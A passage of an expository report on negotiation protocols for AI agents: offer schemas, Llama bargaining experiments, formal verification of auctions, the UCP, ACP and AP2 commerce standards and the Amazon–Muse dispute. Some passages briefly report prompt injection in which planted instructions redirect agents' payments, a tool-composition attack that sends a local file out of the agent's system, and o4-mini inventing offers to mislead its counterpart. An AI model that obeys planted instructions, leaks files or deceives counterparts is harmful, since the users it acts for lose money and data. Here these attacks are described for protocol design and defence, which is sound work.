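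The researchers wrote an offer schema that fits inside A2A, a standard from Google for messages between AI agents. It has three types of message:

```
offer:            task, turn, share of each good, deadline
accept:           task, turn, which offer
reject_and_exit:  task, turn, reason code
```

The shares in an offer are what the sender wants for itself. The schema also comes with four rules:

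- Each turn number must be one higher than the last.
- The deadline can't change once the task begins.
- For each good, the shares in the two agents' latest offers can't add up to more than 100%.
- An agent can't make an offer that is worse for itself two turns in a row without giving a reason code.

The last two rules would cause problems if a validator applied them literally. If the first agent asks for 80% of A, the second may ask for at most 20%, so it can't disagree. Every ordinary concession is worse for the agent that makes it, so an agent that concedes steadily would have to keep explaining itself. The validator would also need to know each agent's private values to tell which offers are worse.

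Albayaydh and Zhao's validator, like the one in the bicycle sale, sends any message that breaks a firm rule back to its sender. But if a message is valid and only looks like a mistake, such as an offer worse for its sender than the previous one, the validator delivers it with a note attached. This lets researchers count likely mistakes without blocking moves that an agent may have intended. The validator also logs every message.

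The experiment compared agents negotiating in free text, with the schema but no validator, and with both the schema and the validator. The researchers ran each version 30 times with Llama 3.1 8B and 30 times with Llama 4 Scout, always with the same model on both sides. Both are small models, far weaker than the leading ones of 2026.

| Model | Format | Deals reached | Value of completed deals | Standard deviation |
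|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free text | 90% | 75.3% | 10.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Schema only | 100% | 75.8% | 15.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Schema and validator | 100% | 78.2% | 8.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free text | 93.3% | 76.1% | 9.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Schema only | 100% | 83.5% | 6.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Schema and validator | 100% | 82.8% | 5.8 |

The researchers first measured a 70% success rate for Llama 3.1 in free text, 30 points below its rate with the schema, but the program that searched the conversations for agreements had missed some. After fixing it, they measured 90% in a new run and read the three failures themselves. In one, the agents had agreed on 60 units of A and 40 of B without using the word ACCEPT. In another, an agent had written ACCEPT on the same line as the terms instead of on its own line. In the third, an agent had accepted its own counter-proposal. Counting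 the first two as deals gives 29 successes out of 30, or about 97%, which reduces the gap to about 3 points. The researchers didn't check Llama 4 Scout's two failures this way.

In a real market, an agreement that the software doesn't recognise is a lost sale, so explicit acceptances are useful even if the agents are no better at bargaining. But a protocol can include them and still allow free text. When agents in Liang and Xu's experiment could send messages, a deal still required an acceptance in a separate field. A language model then recovered the terms from the conversation, and when a second model checked 300 negotiations, the two always agreed on whether there was a deal. The remaining errors were about units, with GPT-4o-mini entering a price per unit instead of the total payment in four cases.

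The schema did little to help Llama 3.1 find better trades, since the model's completed deals were worth about as much as an equal split in every format. Llama 4 Scout did find better trades with the schema. Having separate fields for A and B may have led it to trade one good for the other, but the free-text agents also got less guidance in their instructions.

Adding the validator made Llama 3.1's results much more consistent. The change in consistency for Llama 4 Scout was small enough to be chance, and the average value of its deals fell slightly, although Albayaydh and Zhao say that both models became more consistent.

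Their sealed-bid auctions all used the schema and the validator, so the results don't show the effect of free text. Llama 4 Scout's winning bids were always honest, while Llama 3.1's were honest only 3.3% of the time and ranged from $75 to $100 for an item worth $90 to the bidder. The closest rival valued the item at $65, so the error was harmless here, but a bid of $75 would have lost to a rival bidding $80.

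In a third task, three agents had to divide five jobs among themselves, each knowing only its own costs. All three had to accept the same division, out of 243 possible ones, within six rounds. They agreed in one of 24 attempts, and that deal reached only 52.2% efficiency. The task couldn't have compared the formats even if it had gone well, because a programming mistake gave the supposedly free-text agents the same strict format as the others. The task may have been too hard for an 8B model, but the researchers kept no transcripts that could confirm this.

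### What the text was for

The four bargaining studies measured different things:

| Study | Measure | With text | Without text |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When LLM Agents Negotiate* | Deals reached | 98.9% | 96.4% |
| | Joint surplus realised | 95.4% | 92.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Agent's share, Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.0% | 70.6% |
| | Agent's share, Grok 4.20 | 58.8% | 63.0% |
| | Agent's share, GPT-4o-mini | 18.8% | 21.6% |
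| *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* | Deals reached, Llama 3.1 8B | About 97% | 100% |
| | Deals reached, Llama 4 Scout | 93.3% | 100% |
| | Value of deals, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.3% | 75.8%, or 78.2% with validator |
| | Value of deals, Llama 4 Scout | 76.1% | 83.5%, or 82.8% with validator |
| Shah and colleagues | Median house prices, four models | $225,000–$228,500 | $225,000–$228,000 |

The text served a different purpose in each study, which explains much of the apparent conflict between the results. In the supply-chain talks, it accompanied offers that already contained the important information, and a couple of models seem to have used it as an aid. When the agent bargained against Zhang and colleagues' program, the text added tone to an already fixed price, so it could distract the agent but rarely inform it. In Albayaydh and Zhao's free-text version, the text had to contain the terms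 themselves, and software sometimes misread them. The buyer and seller of the house had little to tell each other except their limits, which they were supposed to hide.

Text has a bigger job when one side knows something that the other needs to know. Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2024), in *GLEE*, built a benchmark that covers both situations. It compares free language with short structured messages in three kinds of game:

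- **Bargaining:** two agents divide a sum of money that shrinks with each delay.
- **Negotiation:** a buyer and a seller haggle over the price of a product.
- **Persuasion:** the seller knows whether a product is good, the buyer has only a rough idea, and the price is fixed. The game repeats with a new product each round.

The researchers collected more than 80,000 games between 13 models, with varying time limits and amounts of information. They found that the form of communication significantly affected efficiency, fairness and the agents' individual gains. Its effects depended on the other rules and on which models were playing, so an average effect of text across all the games would mean very little. No model was best throughout, because each one's results depended on its opponent.

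When agents divide money, the wording of an offer can change how it sounds but not what it is worth. Shapira and colleagues give the example of an agent that proposes a 40–60 split. It could say that the other side's expertise matters more, or that it has already invested heavily itself. The split is the same either way, so two agents that care only about money should ignore the difference in wording.

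In the persuasion game, the seller's message may be the buyer's only evidence. Suppose a bicycle costs $80, and half of all bicycles are worth $100 to the buyer while the rest are faulty and worth nothing. Without any information, the buyer expects a bicycle to be worth $50 and refuses, so even the good ones go unsold. If the seller honestly says which ones are good, the buyer gains $20 on each. If the seller calls every bicycle good and the buyer believes it, the buyer loses an average of $30 per bicycle. A seller that expects to return next round has some reason to be honest, because a cheated buyer may stop believing it.

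So text can help or harm in this game, depending on whether the seller is honest and whether the buyer is right to believe the seller's claims. A yes-or-no field labelled "good condition" would carry the same risk.

The four bargaining studies probably understate how useful free text can be. They all fixed the issues in advance, so no agent could have used a message to discover a missing term, as the bicycle shop might have done by asking about slow delivery.

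### How hostile the counterparts were

Zhang and colleagues' Adversarial program is the closest any of the four came to an attacker, and most models earned less against it than against any other type. Silencing its messages raised Claude Opus 4.6's share by 6.5 points and Grok 4.20's by 6.0, compared with 3.6 and 4.2 across all six types. These are rough estimates from about 40 silent negotiations per model, but they fit the idea that written pressure lowers an agent's earnings beyond the effect of hard bargaining. However, GPT-5.2 only put a decision and a tone into words, so this counterpart wasn't designed to plant instructions or get the agent to reveal its limit.

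In the other three studies, copies of one model faced each other with ordinary instructions and were not told to attack. They still sometimes misled each other, as o4-mini did with its invented offers. The persuasion game in *GLEE* creates a milder kind of hostility by giving the seller a reason to exaggerate. Albayaydh and Zhao acknowledge that their validator can't detect manipulation that stays within the schema, and they didn't test it against an agent trying to get around it.

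The bargaining figures therefore include the loss from removing text but very little of the benefit. Elsewhere, attacks through text have caused much larger losses than the 2.6 points of surplus that Liang and Xu's agents lost without text. In Magentic Marketplace, planted instructions often redirected every payment made by the weaker models.

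## What can be proved about a negotiation protocol

A proof can cover every negotiation that a protocol allows, including ones nobody has tried, while experiments show only how particular models behaved in particular negotiations. Such proofs are possible when the protocol has a fixed set of message types, because a program can work through everything an offer, an acceptance or a withdrawal might do. A program can't do this for English, where "65, then" might be an offer or an acceptance depending on the reader.

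A marketplace might claim that its negotiations always end with both sides agreeing on whether they have a deal, that participants obey its rules, or that honesty is in their interest. Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, the midpoint rule makes it clear who has agreed to what, but participants can gain by lying.

### An acceptance that crosses a withdrawal

Suppose the bicycle seller has offered the bike for $65, and the two agents message each other directly, with no validator to put their messages in order. The seller may withdraw the offer until an acceptance arrives, and the buyer may accept it until a withdrawal arrives. Each agent ignores a message that comes too late.

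A model checker is a program that tests such rules by following every possible sequence of events. It starts from the first state below, makes every move the rules allow, and stops when it finds no new states:

| State | Seller's record | Buyer's record | Messages in transit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offer open | Undecided | None |
| 2 | No deal | Undecided | Withdrawal |
| 3 | Offer open | Deal | Acceptance |
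| 4 | No deal | No deal | None |
| 5 | Deal | Deal | None |
| 6 | No deal | Deal | Both |
| 7 | No deal | Deal | Acceptance |
| 8 | No deal | Deal | Withdrawal |
| 9 | No deal | Deal | None |

The negotiation can end in state 4, 5 or 9. In state 9, the buyer expects a bike that the seller may already have sold to somebody else. The checker also reports how the negotiation reached state 9. The seller withdrew (state 2), the buyer accepted before the withdrawal arrived (state 6), and each agent then ignored the other's message (states 7 and 9).

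One repair is to delay the effect of a withdrawal. The seller stays bound by any acceptance until the buyer confirms the withdrawal, and the buyer can't confirm once it has accepted. If a withdrawal and an acceptance cross, the acceptance takes effect and both sides record a deal. The repaired protocol also has nine states, but it can end in only two of them, and the records match in both.

The repair requires an extra message, and the seller can't safely offer the bike to anyone else while it waits for the confirmation. If the network lost that confirmation, the seller would wait forever. The proof doesn't cover that case because, in the model, every message arrives.

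*AgentRFC* (2026) applies model checking to current standards for communication between AI agents. It describes them in TLA+, a language for specifying how systems change state, and includes attacks such as prompt injection among the possible steps. When the checker finds a fault, the sequence of events that led to it becomes a test for real software. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) examines five standards, including A2A, and what happens when software combines them. In one attack, an instruction from one tool makes an agent read a local file with a second tool and send the contents out through the first. A sound offer protocol wouldn't prevent this if the agent had both tools available during the negotiation.

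### The Contract Net, state by state

Researchers have checked the Contract Net in the same way, using coloured Petri nets. In these diagrams, tokens represent the agents' states and messages, and they move when an agent sends or receives a message. The "colour" is data attached to a token, such as a bidder's number.

Jonathan Billington and Amar Kumar Gupta analysed the basic protocol in a paper for the *Eighth Workshop and Tutorial on Practical Use of Coloured Petri Nets* (Jensen, 2007). *Modelling and Analysing the Contract Net Protocol* (Billington, Gupta and Gallasch, 2008) covers an extended version, in which the manager first makes a provisional award and the losing bidders can improve their bids.

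| Bidders | States, basic version | States, extended version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 |
| 2 | 54 | 115 |
| 3 | 290 | 934 |
| 4 | 1,578 | 7,761 |
| 5 | 8,798 | 63,542 |
| 6 | 50,238 | – |

In every case, the manager and the bidders finished with matching records of who had won, if anyone. The basic version always ends, but the extended version can loop forever if the manager keeps changing its decision. For the extended version, the analysis therefore shows only that the protocol can still end from any point.

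The number of states grows quickly with the number of bidders. The basic version took two minutes to check with five bidders and 68 minutes with six, and the extended version took 21 minutes with five. The researchers conjecture that their results hold for any number of bidders, but they didn't prove it.

Leaving out prices and deadlines and assuming that no message gets lost kept the models this small. Leaving out prices is harmless, since the amount of a bid doesn't affect whether the records match. Deadlines matter because a bid can arrive late. *Modeling and Analysis of Reliable Contract Net Protocol* (Boukredera, Maamri and Aknine, 2013) uses Petri nets with timing to address this and other faults.

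Adding detail can make a full check impractical. Another paper in Jensen's volume, by Bacarin and colleagues, models farms that negotiate supply contracts through auctions, ballots and bargaining. Even on a simplified version of the auction part, the checker ran for almost 12 hours and found 241,569 states without finishing. The researchers still found a mistake that could stop the next round of negotiation from starting.

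Researchers need a general proof to cover any number of bidders. Such a proof usually relies on an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that no move can make false. For the repaired bicycle protocol, one invariant is that the seller never records "no deal" after the buyer has accepted. *TLAPS-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on writing such proofs in TLA+. The agents use a model checker to test possible invariants on small cases, and a separate proof checker checks the final proof.

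### Checking who kept to the rules

A proof about a protocol's rules doesn't ensure that agents follow them. A validator can block a forbidden message, but it can't make an agent reply or hand over a bicycle it has agreed to sell.

In 1999, Mahadevan Venkatraman and Munindar Singh proposed checking observed messages against the public commitments they create. They wrote the commitments in temporal logic, which can express rules such as "if the buyer pays, the seller later delivers". Suppose a message log shows an offer to deliver by Friday, an acceptance on Monday and a payment on Tuesday. If there is no delivery by Saturday, the seller has broken its commitment. If the offer had no delivery date, no one could ever prove a breach from the log, because the seller might still deliver later. Every commitment therefore needs a deadline to be enforceable.

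The two agents' logs may also show the same messages in different orders. Venkatraman and Singh dealt with this by tracking which earlier messages could have influenced each new one. In the bicycle sale, this would show whether the buyer accepted before or after receiving the withdrawal, if its software reported this accurately.

An observer can follow a conversation with a Petri net too. In *Representing Conversations for Scalable Overhearing* (2011), each place in the net stands for a joint state of the agents, such as "proposal received and under consideration". The Contract Net model also includes the deadline, so the manager can't respond to proposals until it passes.

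In 2003, Ulle Endriss, Nicolas Maudet, Fariba Sadri and Francesca Toni studied how to establish in advance that an agent will comply with a protocol, for agents whose programs consist of logical rules. They distinguished agents that never send a forbidden message, which include agents that never send anything, from agents that also reply whenever the protocol requires it.

A language model has no short list of rules to inspect, but ordinary software around it can guarantee both properties. The software blocks invalid messages and sends a rejection if the model hasn't produced a valid reply in time. The guarantees hold whatever the model does, though the automatic rejection may end some negotiations that a later reply would have saved.

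### Proving that honesty pays

To check incentives, a program has to compare what an agent gets by being honest with what it could get by lying. If there are few possible prices, the program can try every case. Under the midpoint rule with prices in $10 steps from $0 to $100, there are 11 possible minimums for the seller, 11 reports it could make and 11 reports from the buyer, which gives 1,331 cases. One of them is the seller with a $60 minimum that gains by reporting $90. With prices in whole cents over the bicycle schema's range of $0 to $1,000, there would be about 10¹⁵ cases, and checking them all at a billion per second would take about 12 days.

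Auctions with several bidders are harder still. *Proving soundness of combinatorial Vickrey auctions and generating verified executable code* (Caminati, Kerber and colleagues, 2013) describes a model checker that took just over an hour on an auction with four bidders and three possible bids. The only property it checked was that the highest bidder would eventually believe it had won.

Emmanuel Tadjouddine, Frank Guerin and Wamberto Vasconcelos avoided this growth by replacing amounts with comparisons and removing irrelevant variables. In a second-price auction, whether a lie can help depends only on the order of three numbers: the bidder's value, its bid and the highest rival bid. Three numbers can be ordered in 13 ways, counting ties, so 13 cases cover all possible amounts. *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (2016) reports that, with such simplifications, a model checker took a quarter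 of a second to verify that honest bidding is always best for any number of bidders.

A proof assistant can handle more complicated auctions. People write the argument in a formal language, and the software checks every step. Caminati and colleagues used the proof assistant Isabelle to study VCG auctions of several goods. They proved that every valid set of bids leads to exactly one outcome, that no item goes to two bidders, and that no payment is negative, but they did not prove that honest bidding is best.

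They also aimed to produce working software from the same definitions. This required two descriptions of the auction, a textbook-style definition of the winning allocation and a procedure for finding it. Isabelle can turn the procedure into a program, but someone must prove that it agrees with the definition. That proof was unfinished in 2013, and *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* reports that the researchers later completed it.

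Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues (2015), in *Computer-aided Verification in Mechanism Design*, dealt with incentives by comparing two runs of the same program. The program calculates one agent's gain. The agent's true value is the same in both runs, but it reports that value honestly in run 1 and may report anything in run 2. Their programming language lets them state the goal as a type, a label that the software checks:

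gain₁ ≥ gain₂.

Researchers have verified VCG and a more complicated method that can turn any rule for choosing outcomes into one that rewards honesty on average. The method uses VCG to choose a stand-in for each agent's report, then applies the rule to the stand-ins. The proof has to show that the stand-ins follow the same distribution as honest reports. The guarantee holds if the other agents are honest and the designer knows how their values are distributed.

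Automatic solvers handled all but three steps of this second proof and ran out of time on those. The researchers proved them by hand, which took most of their time. Checking a finished proof takes much less work than writing one, so a marketplace could send the proof to participants to check for themselves.

In *A Foundational Framework for the Specification and Verification of Mechanism Design*, Jouvelot and Gallego Arias (2022) criticized this approach for relying on custom tools and unproved assumptions, including some about probability. Gallego Arias had also worked on the earlier proofs. They used Coq, a proof assistant whose core checker has about 10,000 lines of code, to prove that second-price and VCG auctions reward honesty.

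Their proof represents gains as natural numbers, which can't be negative, so in the proof a buyer that pays $90 for a bicycle worth $65 to it gains zero instead of losing $25. The result still holds for real money, because honest bidders never pay more than an item is worth to them, but the proof doesn't show that overbidding can lose money.

### Logics that can design a protocol

Another approach uses Strategy Logic, a formal language for statements about every strategy an agent might choose. *Rational Synthesis* (2009) explains that it can express whether a game has a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent gains by changing only its own. In 2021, Bastien Maubert, Munyque Mittelmann, Aniello Murano and Laurent Perrussel used a version with numerical values to state properties such as strategy-proofness and check whether an auction has them. The memory needed for this check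 grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but the time may grow exponentially.

The same four researchers reversed the task in 2022, so that a designer states the properties and a program looks for a mechanism that has them. They solved this problem when the number of possible actions is limited and when agents take turns, and most structured offer protocols meet both conditions. Impossibility results still apply, so if a designer asked for the full combination of properties that Myerson and Satterthwaite ruled out, the only correct answer would be that no such mechanism exists.

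*Discounting in Strategy Logic* (2023) extends Strategy Logic to cover outcomes that lose value with delay, as they must in Rubinstein's bargaining model. It also points out that when agents can't observe everything, no program can answer every question in Strategy Logic, although restricted versions remain solvable. This matters for bargaining because principals normally keep their limits private.

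### Proofs written by AI

AI has made formal proofs much cheaper to write. For *EconCSLib*, Garg (2026) had AI agents translate research papers on economics and computation into Lean, another proof assistant. By July 2026, the agents had fully formalised 20 papers and partly formalised four more, in 986,391 lines of code, none of which Garg wrote himself. At standard prices, the first 13 papers and about five unfinished ones would have cost roughly $16,000, or around $1,000 each.

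The agents found no fatal errors in these papers. They did find unstated assumptions, minor mistakes and some true theorems with incorrect proofs.

Lean can check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement matches the paper's claim. Garg reports that most errors occur in translating claims into Lean. For example, the AI sometimes assumed something it was supposed to prove. To catch such errors, one model translates the Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics without seeing the paper, and another compares the result with the original claim. The checking models may make the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the Lean statement, and people have checked few of the translations.

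A separate project of the same name, *EconCSLib* (Bei, Ma and colleagues, 2026), relies more on people. Experts choose the definitions and check that they describe the intended economic model, while AI helps with the proofs. The library has more than 1,300 theorems and lemmas and covers second-price auctions, VCG and Roger Myerson's revenue-maximising auction. It is probably the better starting point for a marketplace that wants to publish a guarantee, because experts check the definitions, and a mistake in a shared definition would affect every proof that uses it.

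Researchers have also begun to publish new auction results with Lean proofs. *Computing Multi-Slot First-Price Pacing Equilibria at Scale via Entropic Smoothing* (2026), which studies advertising auctions, has machine-checked proofs for every theorem in its main technical sections. It also lists what Lean did not check, including a standard convergence result for one of its algorithms.

### What the theorems take for granted

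These proofs about honest bidding assume that each bidder acts alone under one name. The VCG theorem is true, but the bidder for the lamp and the lock could still save $2 by using two names. Caminati and colleagues expected formal methods to have only a secondary effect on auctions, because the best-known failures came from threats, collusion and badly chosen rules. In one type of failure, the seller sets the second licence's reserve price at the first one's sale price, so a bidder can win the first with a bid so high that only a monopolist could afford the second.

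A verified auction program also needs unverified code to connect it to the rest of a business. For example, Caminati and colleagues' program takes prices as ratios of whole numbers, while people usually enter decimals. A conversion mistake can be expensive. In the bicycle schema, the price is in cents, so a seller's agent that enters 65 instead of 6500 offers the bike for 65 cents. The signature is valid, the validator passes the offer, and the buyer can accept it without breaking any rule.

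A theorem about a protocol cannot establish whether the principal gave its agent the right valuation. A buyer might tell its agent that a bike is worth $90 without mentioning that this includes delivery. The agent can then honestly bid $90 in an auction that excludes delivery and pay too much.

The theorems also don't show that an agent will play the best strategy. Some language models bid below their value even when bidding that value is best, and people make similar mistakes. Barthe and colleagues cite a system that matched psychology students in Israel to graduate programmes, where nearly 20% of applicants clearly misreported their preferences although honesty was best for them. In Denver and New Orleans, officials told parents to rank schools honestly, but few trusted the advice.

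Barthe and colleagues hope that proofs which participants can check will increase this trust. An AI agent could run the checker, which few parents could do. But even after checking a proof that honesty is best, a language model may still not bid honestly. The principal can test the model on many auctions with known values, or have an ordinary program submit the limit instead. A proof can cover that program, but not the language model that estimated the limit.

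## Who chooses the protocol

A marketplace's rules can still favour one side even if it can prove that they work as written. In the uniform example, a seller that names a take-it-or-leave-it price gains twice as much as the buyer. The people who write a protocol choose these rules before any agent sends a message. Most of the people writing the shopping protocols of 2026 work for companies that sell goods, run AI agents or process payments.

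### How the rules divide the surplus

A protocol could use a coin toss to decide who names the price. In the uniform example, each party's expected gain would then be $6.25, and the total would stay the same. So, at least in this case, a seller can't justify always naming the price by arguing that it is more efficient.

The rule for what happens when the agents fail to agree can matter even more. Suppose a shop has been buying bicycles at $95 each, and the contract is about to run out. The supplier's minimum is $60 and the shop's maximum is $100. If the contract ends, both sides lose by not agreeing, and two equally patient agents would settle near $80. If it renews at $95 unless both sides agree on a new price, the supplier has no reason to take less. The renewal rule costs the shop about $15 per bicycle.

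Sellers can also benefit from a missing field, even when both sides lose some surplus without it. For example, they may want to leave out a field for returns because it would let buyers' agents compare shops' returns policies as easily as their prices.

Whoever runs the protocol may also see everybody's offers. Suppose three buyers offer $82, $79 and $78 for bicycles at three different shops, and all three shops refuse. Each shop knows only about the offer it received, but a marketplace that runs the protocol and sells its own bicycles knows about all three, and can list its own at $78 with some confidence that three people will buy.

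### Standards for buying, with no counter-offer

Four of the standards that AI agents use in late 2026 cover different parts of a sale:

| Standard | Developed by | What it covers | How a buyer's agent can change the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent2Agent (A2A) | Google | Messages between agents | Only through an added schema |
| Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) | Google, with Shopify and several retailers | Shopping, from search to delivery | Through the seller's discounts |
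| Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) | OpenAI, Stripe and Meta | Product listings, carts and checkout | Through the seller's discounts |
| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Google | Proof of what the buyer approved | Not at all |

Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. A2A does not specify the content of a negotiation, so Albayaydh and Zhao had to write their own offer schema to use inside it.

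UCP is much more specific. A purchase goes through these steps, according to UCP's *Checkout Capability* and Amazon's instructions for merchants that use it:

1. The agent opens a checkout session by naming the items it wants. The business replies with prices, a total and a list of anything missing.
2. The agent fills the gaps, for example by adding an address, and can change the quantity. The business recalculates the total.
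3. When the business marks the session as ready, the agent sends the payment details and the business places the order. Until then, the agent can cancel.

None of these messages is a counter-offer. Amazon tells merchants never to take a price from anything the agent sends. The closest alternative is a discount code, which the business can apply or reject under UCP's *Discount Extension*. An agent without a code can only pay the full price or leave. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining UCP* that the code "10OFF" takes $3.50 off a $35 bouquet in a demonstration by Google.

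In UCP's documentation, "negotiation" means that each side publishes a list of the features it supports and the business works out which ones they have in common. Any company can add features under its own internet domain without asking permission. A bicycle marketplace could therefore publish a counter-offer feature with a single price field, and haggling would be possible wherever both sides listed it. A shop that prefers fixed prices would leave it off its list.

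ACP gives sellers similar control. The merchant returns the authoritative version of the cart after every message, and according to ACP's website, businesses control which products agents can buy and how those products appear. OpenAI and Stripe published the standard in September 2025, together with Instant Checkout, a service for buying things inside ChatGPT. OpenAI retired that service in March 2026, according to Eco's *Agent payment protocols compared*, but xpay's *ACP* lists a new stable version of the standard from April and names OpenAI, Stripe and Meta as the members of the steering committee.

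AP2 is used after the price is set. It uses signed records called mandates, as the industry body AAIF explains in *How does agentic commerce work*. An open mandate records the buyer's limits, and a closed one ties the buyer's approval to a particular purchase. A seller that saw a $100 limit before naming a price could ask for the full $100. When UCP and AP2 are used together, the agent creates and sends the mandates for a purchase only after the business has signed the checkout with its price. An agent could still reveal the buyer's limits by showing the seller an open mandate before then.

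### Who gets the last word

UCP makes the business's record of the sale authoritative. If an agent tries to cancel while an order is going through, the two messages can cross, like the acceptance and the withdrawal in the bicycle sale. The agent must then treat the sale as live until the business reports it cancelled. This keeps the two sides' records consistent, but the buyer has to rely on the seller's version. A checkout signed under AP2 gives the buyer some protection because it proves what price the seller quoted.

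The business can also take the agent out of the purchase by marking the session as needing escalation. The agent then gives the buyer a link to continue, typically on the business's own site. Some purchases need this, such as an expensive order that company policy requires a person to approve. But the business decides when to escalate, and a shop that earns money from advertising has a reason to bring people back to its own pages.

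UCP still carries some free text, since sellers can write ordinary sentences in product titles and error messages. Its documentation describes the message text as explanation for humans, and each message also has a code that software can read. A buyer's agent could act on the code and keep the text away from its language model. Otherwise the seller could plant instructions there, as the businesses in Magentic Marketplace did in their descriptions. The buyer's agent mostly sends item numbers, quantities and addresses, so it has much less room to influence the seller.

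The Tech Council controls UCP's official features. Until April 2026 its members were Google, Shopify, Etsy, Target and Wayfair. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe then joined, bringing it to ten members out of a possible sixteen. *UCP Tech Council expands* reports that the council meets every week to debate and vote on changes, and publishes its minutes. Four members run shops or marketplaces, and another supplies software to shops. No member is a consumer organisation. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon offer AI assistants, so they might be expected to represent buyers, but all four also sell advertising.

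UCP's website names 50 endorsing companies, including Visa, Carrefour and Zalando, but only 26 sites had adopted it, according to Rijo's article of September 2026. A count of sites can understate use, since one site may be a marketplace with thousands of sellers. Even so, most of the endorsing companies probably weren't yet selling through UCP.

### Amazon shuts out Muse

A shared standard doesn't oblige any company to let other companies' agents in. On 20 September 2026, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new personal AI agent, from its store. Customers who sent Muse there saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was breaking Amazon's conditions of use. Amazon had asked Meta to remove its store from Muse, and Meta had refused, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*.

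Amazon says that apps that buy from other businesses should do so openly and respect a business's decision not to take part. It compares Muse to food delivery apps, which take orders for restaurants, and to online travel agencies. It also says that Meta never told it Muse would use the store, that Muse doesn't identify itself, and that Muse appears to store customers' login details. Amazon accuses Muse of copying account data and ignoring the personal recommendations on Amazon's pages.

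Meta hasn't publicly responded to the block. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent can't see people's passwords or payment methods, because it uses them from secure storage without reading them. The argument on the customers' side is that they have Amazon accounts, want to buy something there, and would rather have software do it.

The complaint about identification is fair, and the two companies already have a remedy. Both sit on UCP's council, and every UCP request over the web links to the agent's public profile, which includes keys that a business can use to check signatures. Amazon already uses UCP when its assistant, Alexa+, buys from other merchants, and its instructions for those merchants date from August, a month before the block. But it hasn't opened its own store to Muse in the same way.

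The comparison with restaurants is weaker because a restaurant that leaves a delivery app decides only for itself. Many of the goods on Amazon belong to independent sellers, and the block also cut those sellers off from Muse's users.

Money explains a good deal of the dispute. Advertising brings Amazon $68.6 billion a year, nearly 10% of its revenue, and an agent could bypass the advertisements, as Herrera (2026) reports in *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade*. Suppose a marketplace earns a $12 commission and $8 from advertising when a person buys a bicycle, but only the commission when an agent does. If ten customers send agents, letting them in earns

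10 × 12 = $120.

When the marketplace blocks agents, it earns $20 for each customer who comes back to shop in person, so it profits from the block if at least seven of the ten return. Customers are more likely to return to a store they visit out of habit than to a small shop, so mainly the largest platforms have the power to refuse agents.

In this example, a fee of $8 per purchase would remove the reason for the block. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said in November that outside agents might be welcome if they provided a "fair exchange of value". By 25 November, Amazon and Meta had met several times to discuss a deal. Herrera's sources say that the main issues include search results and advertising, and that Amazon also worries about its relationship with its customers. In effect, the two companies are bargaining over which products Muse's users would see and in what order. Neither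 the users nor Amazon's independent sellers are taking part in the talks.

More than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Meta's Muse by October, and Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, wants billions of Muses to work together in a network for people and businesses. If buyers' and sellers' agents dealt with each other inside that network, Meta could set the rules and might see the offers.

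Amazon is also fighting the AI company Perplexity in court. On 21 September, it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading a federal appeals court. Constantin notes that Amazon relies on contract law in both disputes, not on laws against hacking. If courts enforce a store's terms of use against agents, the platform can decide which agents may enter by rewriting those terms.

### What common rules do for weaker agents

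Without a common standard, 50 agents and 50 shops would need 2,500 separate connections. A standard reduces this to 100 implementations, one for each agent and each shop. This helps small shops and new agent companies most, because they couldn't afford to build 2,500 connections, while the largest companies could.

Common rules can also catch expensive misunderstandings. UCP's documentation gives the example of a supplier that sells metal fasteners for $12.99 a kilogram. An agent with old information thinks the supplier sells them by the pound, and orders 2.75 pounds by sending the number 275. If the supplier silently read this as 2.75 kilograms, the buyer would pay $35.72. UCP forbids this and requires the supplier either to reject the quantity or to convert it openly, in which case the buyer gets 1.25 kilograms for $16.24. Because the rule applies to everybody, it would protect even a weak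 agent that never noticed the difference in units.

Fixed prices also protect weak agents. An agent running on a cheap model pays the same price for a given bicycle as one running on an expensive model, though it may be worse at finding the right bicycle.

This depends on the seller showing everybody the same price, but UCP supports prices that change. Since each request identifies the agent's provider, a seller could quote higher prices to customers whose agents rarely compare shops. Identifying agents would answer Amazon's complaint about Muse, but it also gives sellers a new way to discriminate. Auditors could look for this by sending identical requests through different agents. Comparing numbers in standard fields is much easier than comparing thousands of conversations, which is one of the better arguments for a common format.

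UCP's published plans lean towards sellers. They include tools that let businesses use what they know about a user to recommend extra products, and loyalty benefits for people who link their accounts. Shoppers may like both, but the plans don't mention an equivalent tool for buyers, such as a standard way to ask several shops for a better price.

### Opening up the rules

Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a standard that rivals write together normally raises no competition concern if anyone can take part in writing it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to use it, and everyone can get access on fair terms. UCP does well on most of these conditions. It is free to use under an open licence, the council publishes its minutes, and companies don't have to use it. The limited number of voting seats is harder to reconcile with the condition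 that anyone can take part.

The EU's Digital Markets Act goes further for very large platforms, including Amazon's marketplace. It forbids them from ranking their own products above rivals' products, or using sellers' private data to compete with those sellers. The second rule would cover some of what a marketplace learns from refused offers. But neither rule clearly requires Amazon to admit a customer's agent. In the US, New York City's bill and the Federal Trade Commission's proposal on personalised prices cover how sellers may use data about a buyer, and leave the design of the protocol to the companies.

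An open licence lets anyone unhappy with UCP copy it, change it and publish the result, but this gives less protection than it seems to. UCP's naming rules reserve the official names for its governing body, so the copy needs new names, and agents can use it only with shops that list those names. FIPA's standard was also open, but it never attracted enough users to matter much. Seats on the governing body for consumer groups and small sellers would probably give more protection than the right to copy, particularly if some changes, such as those to fees and default terms, needed their consent.

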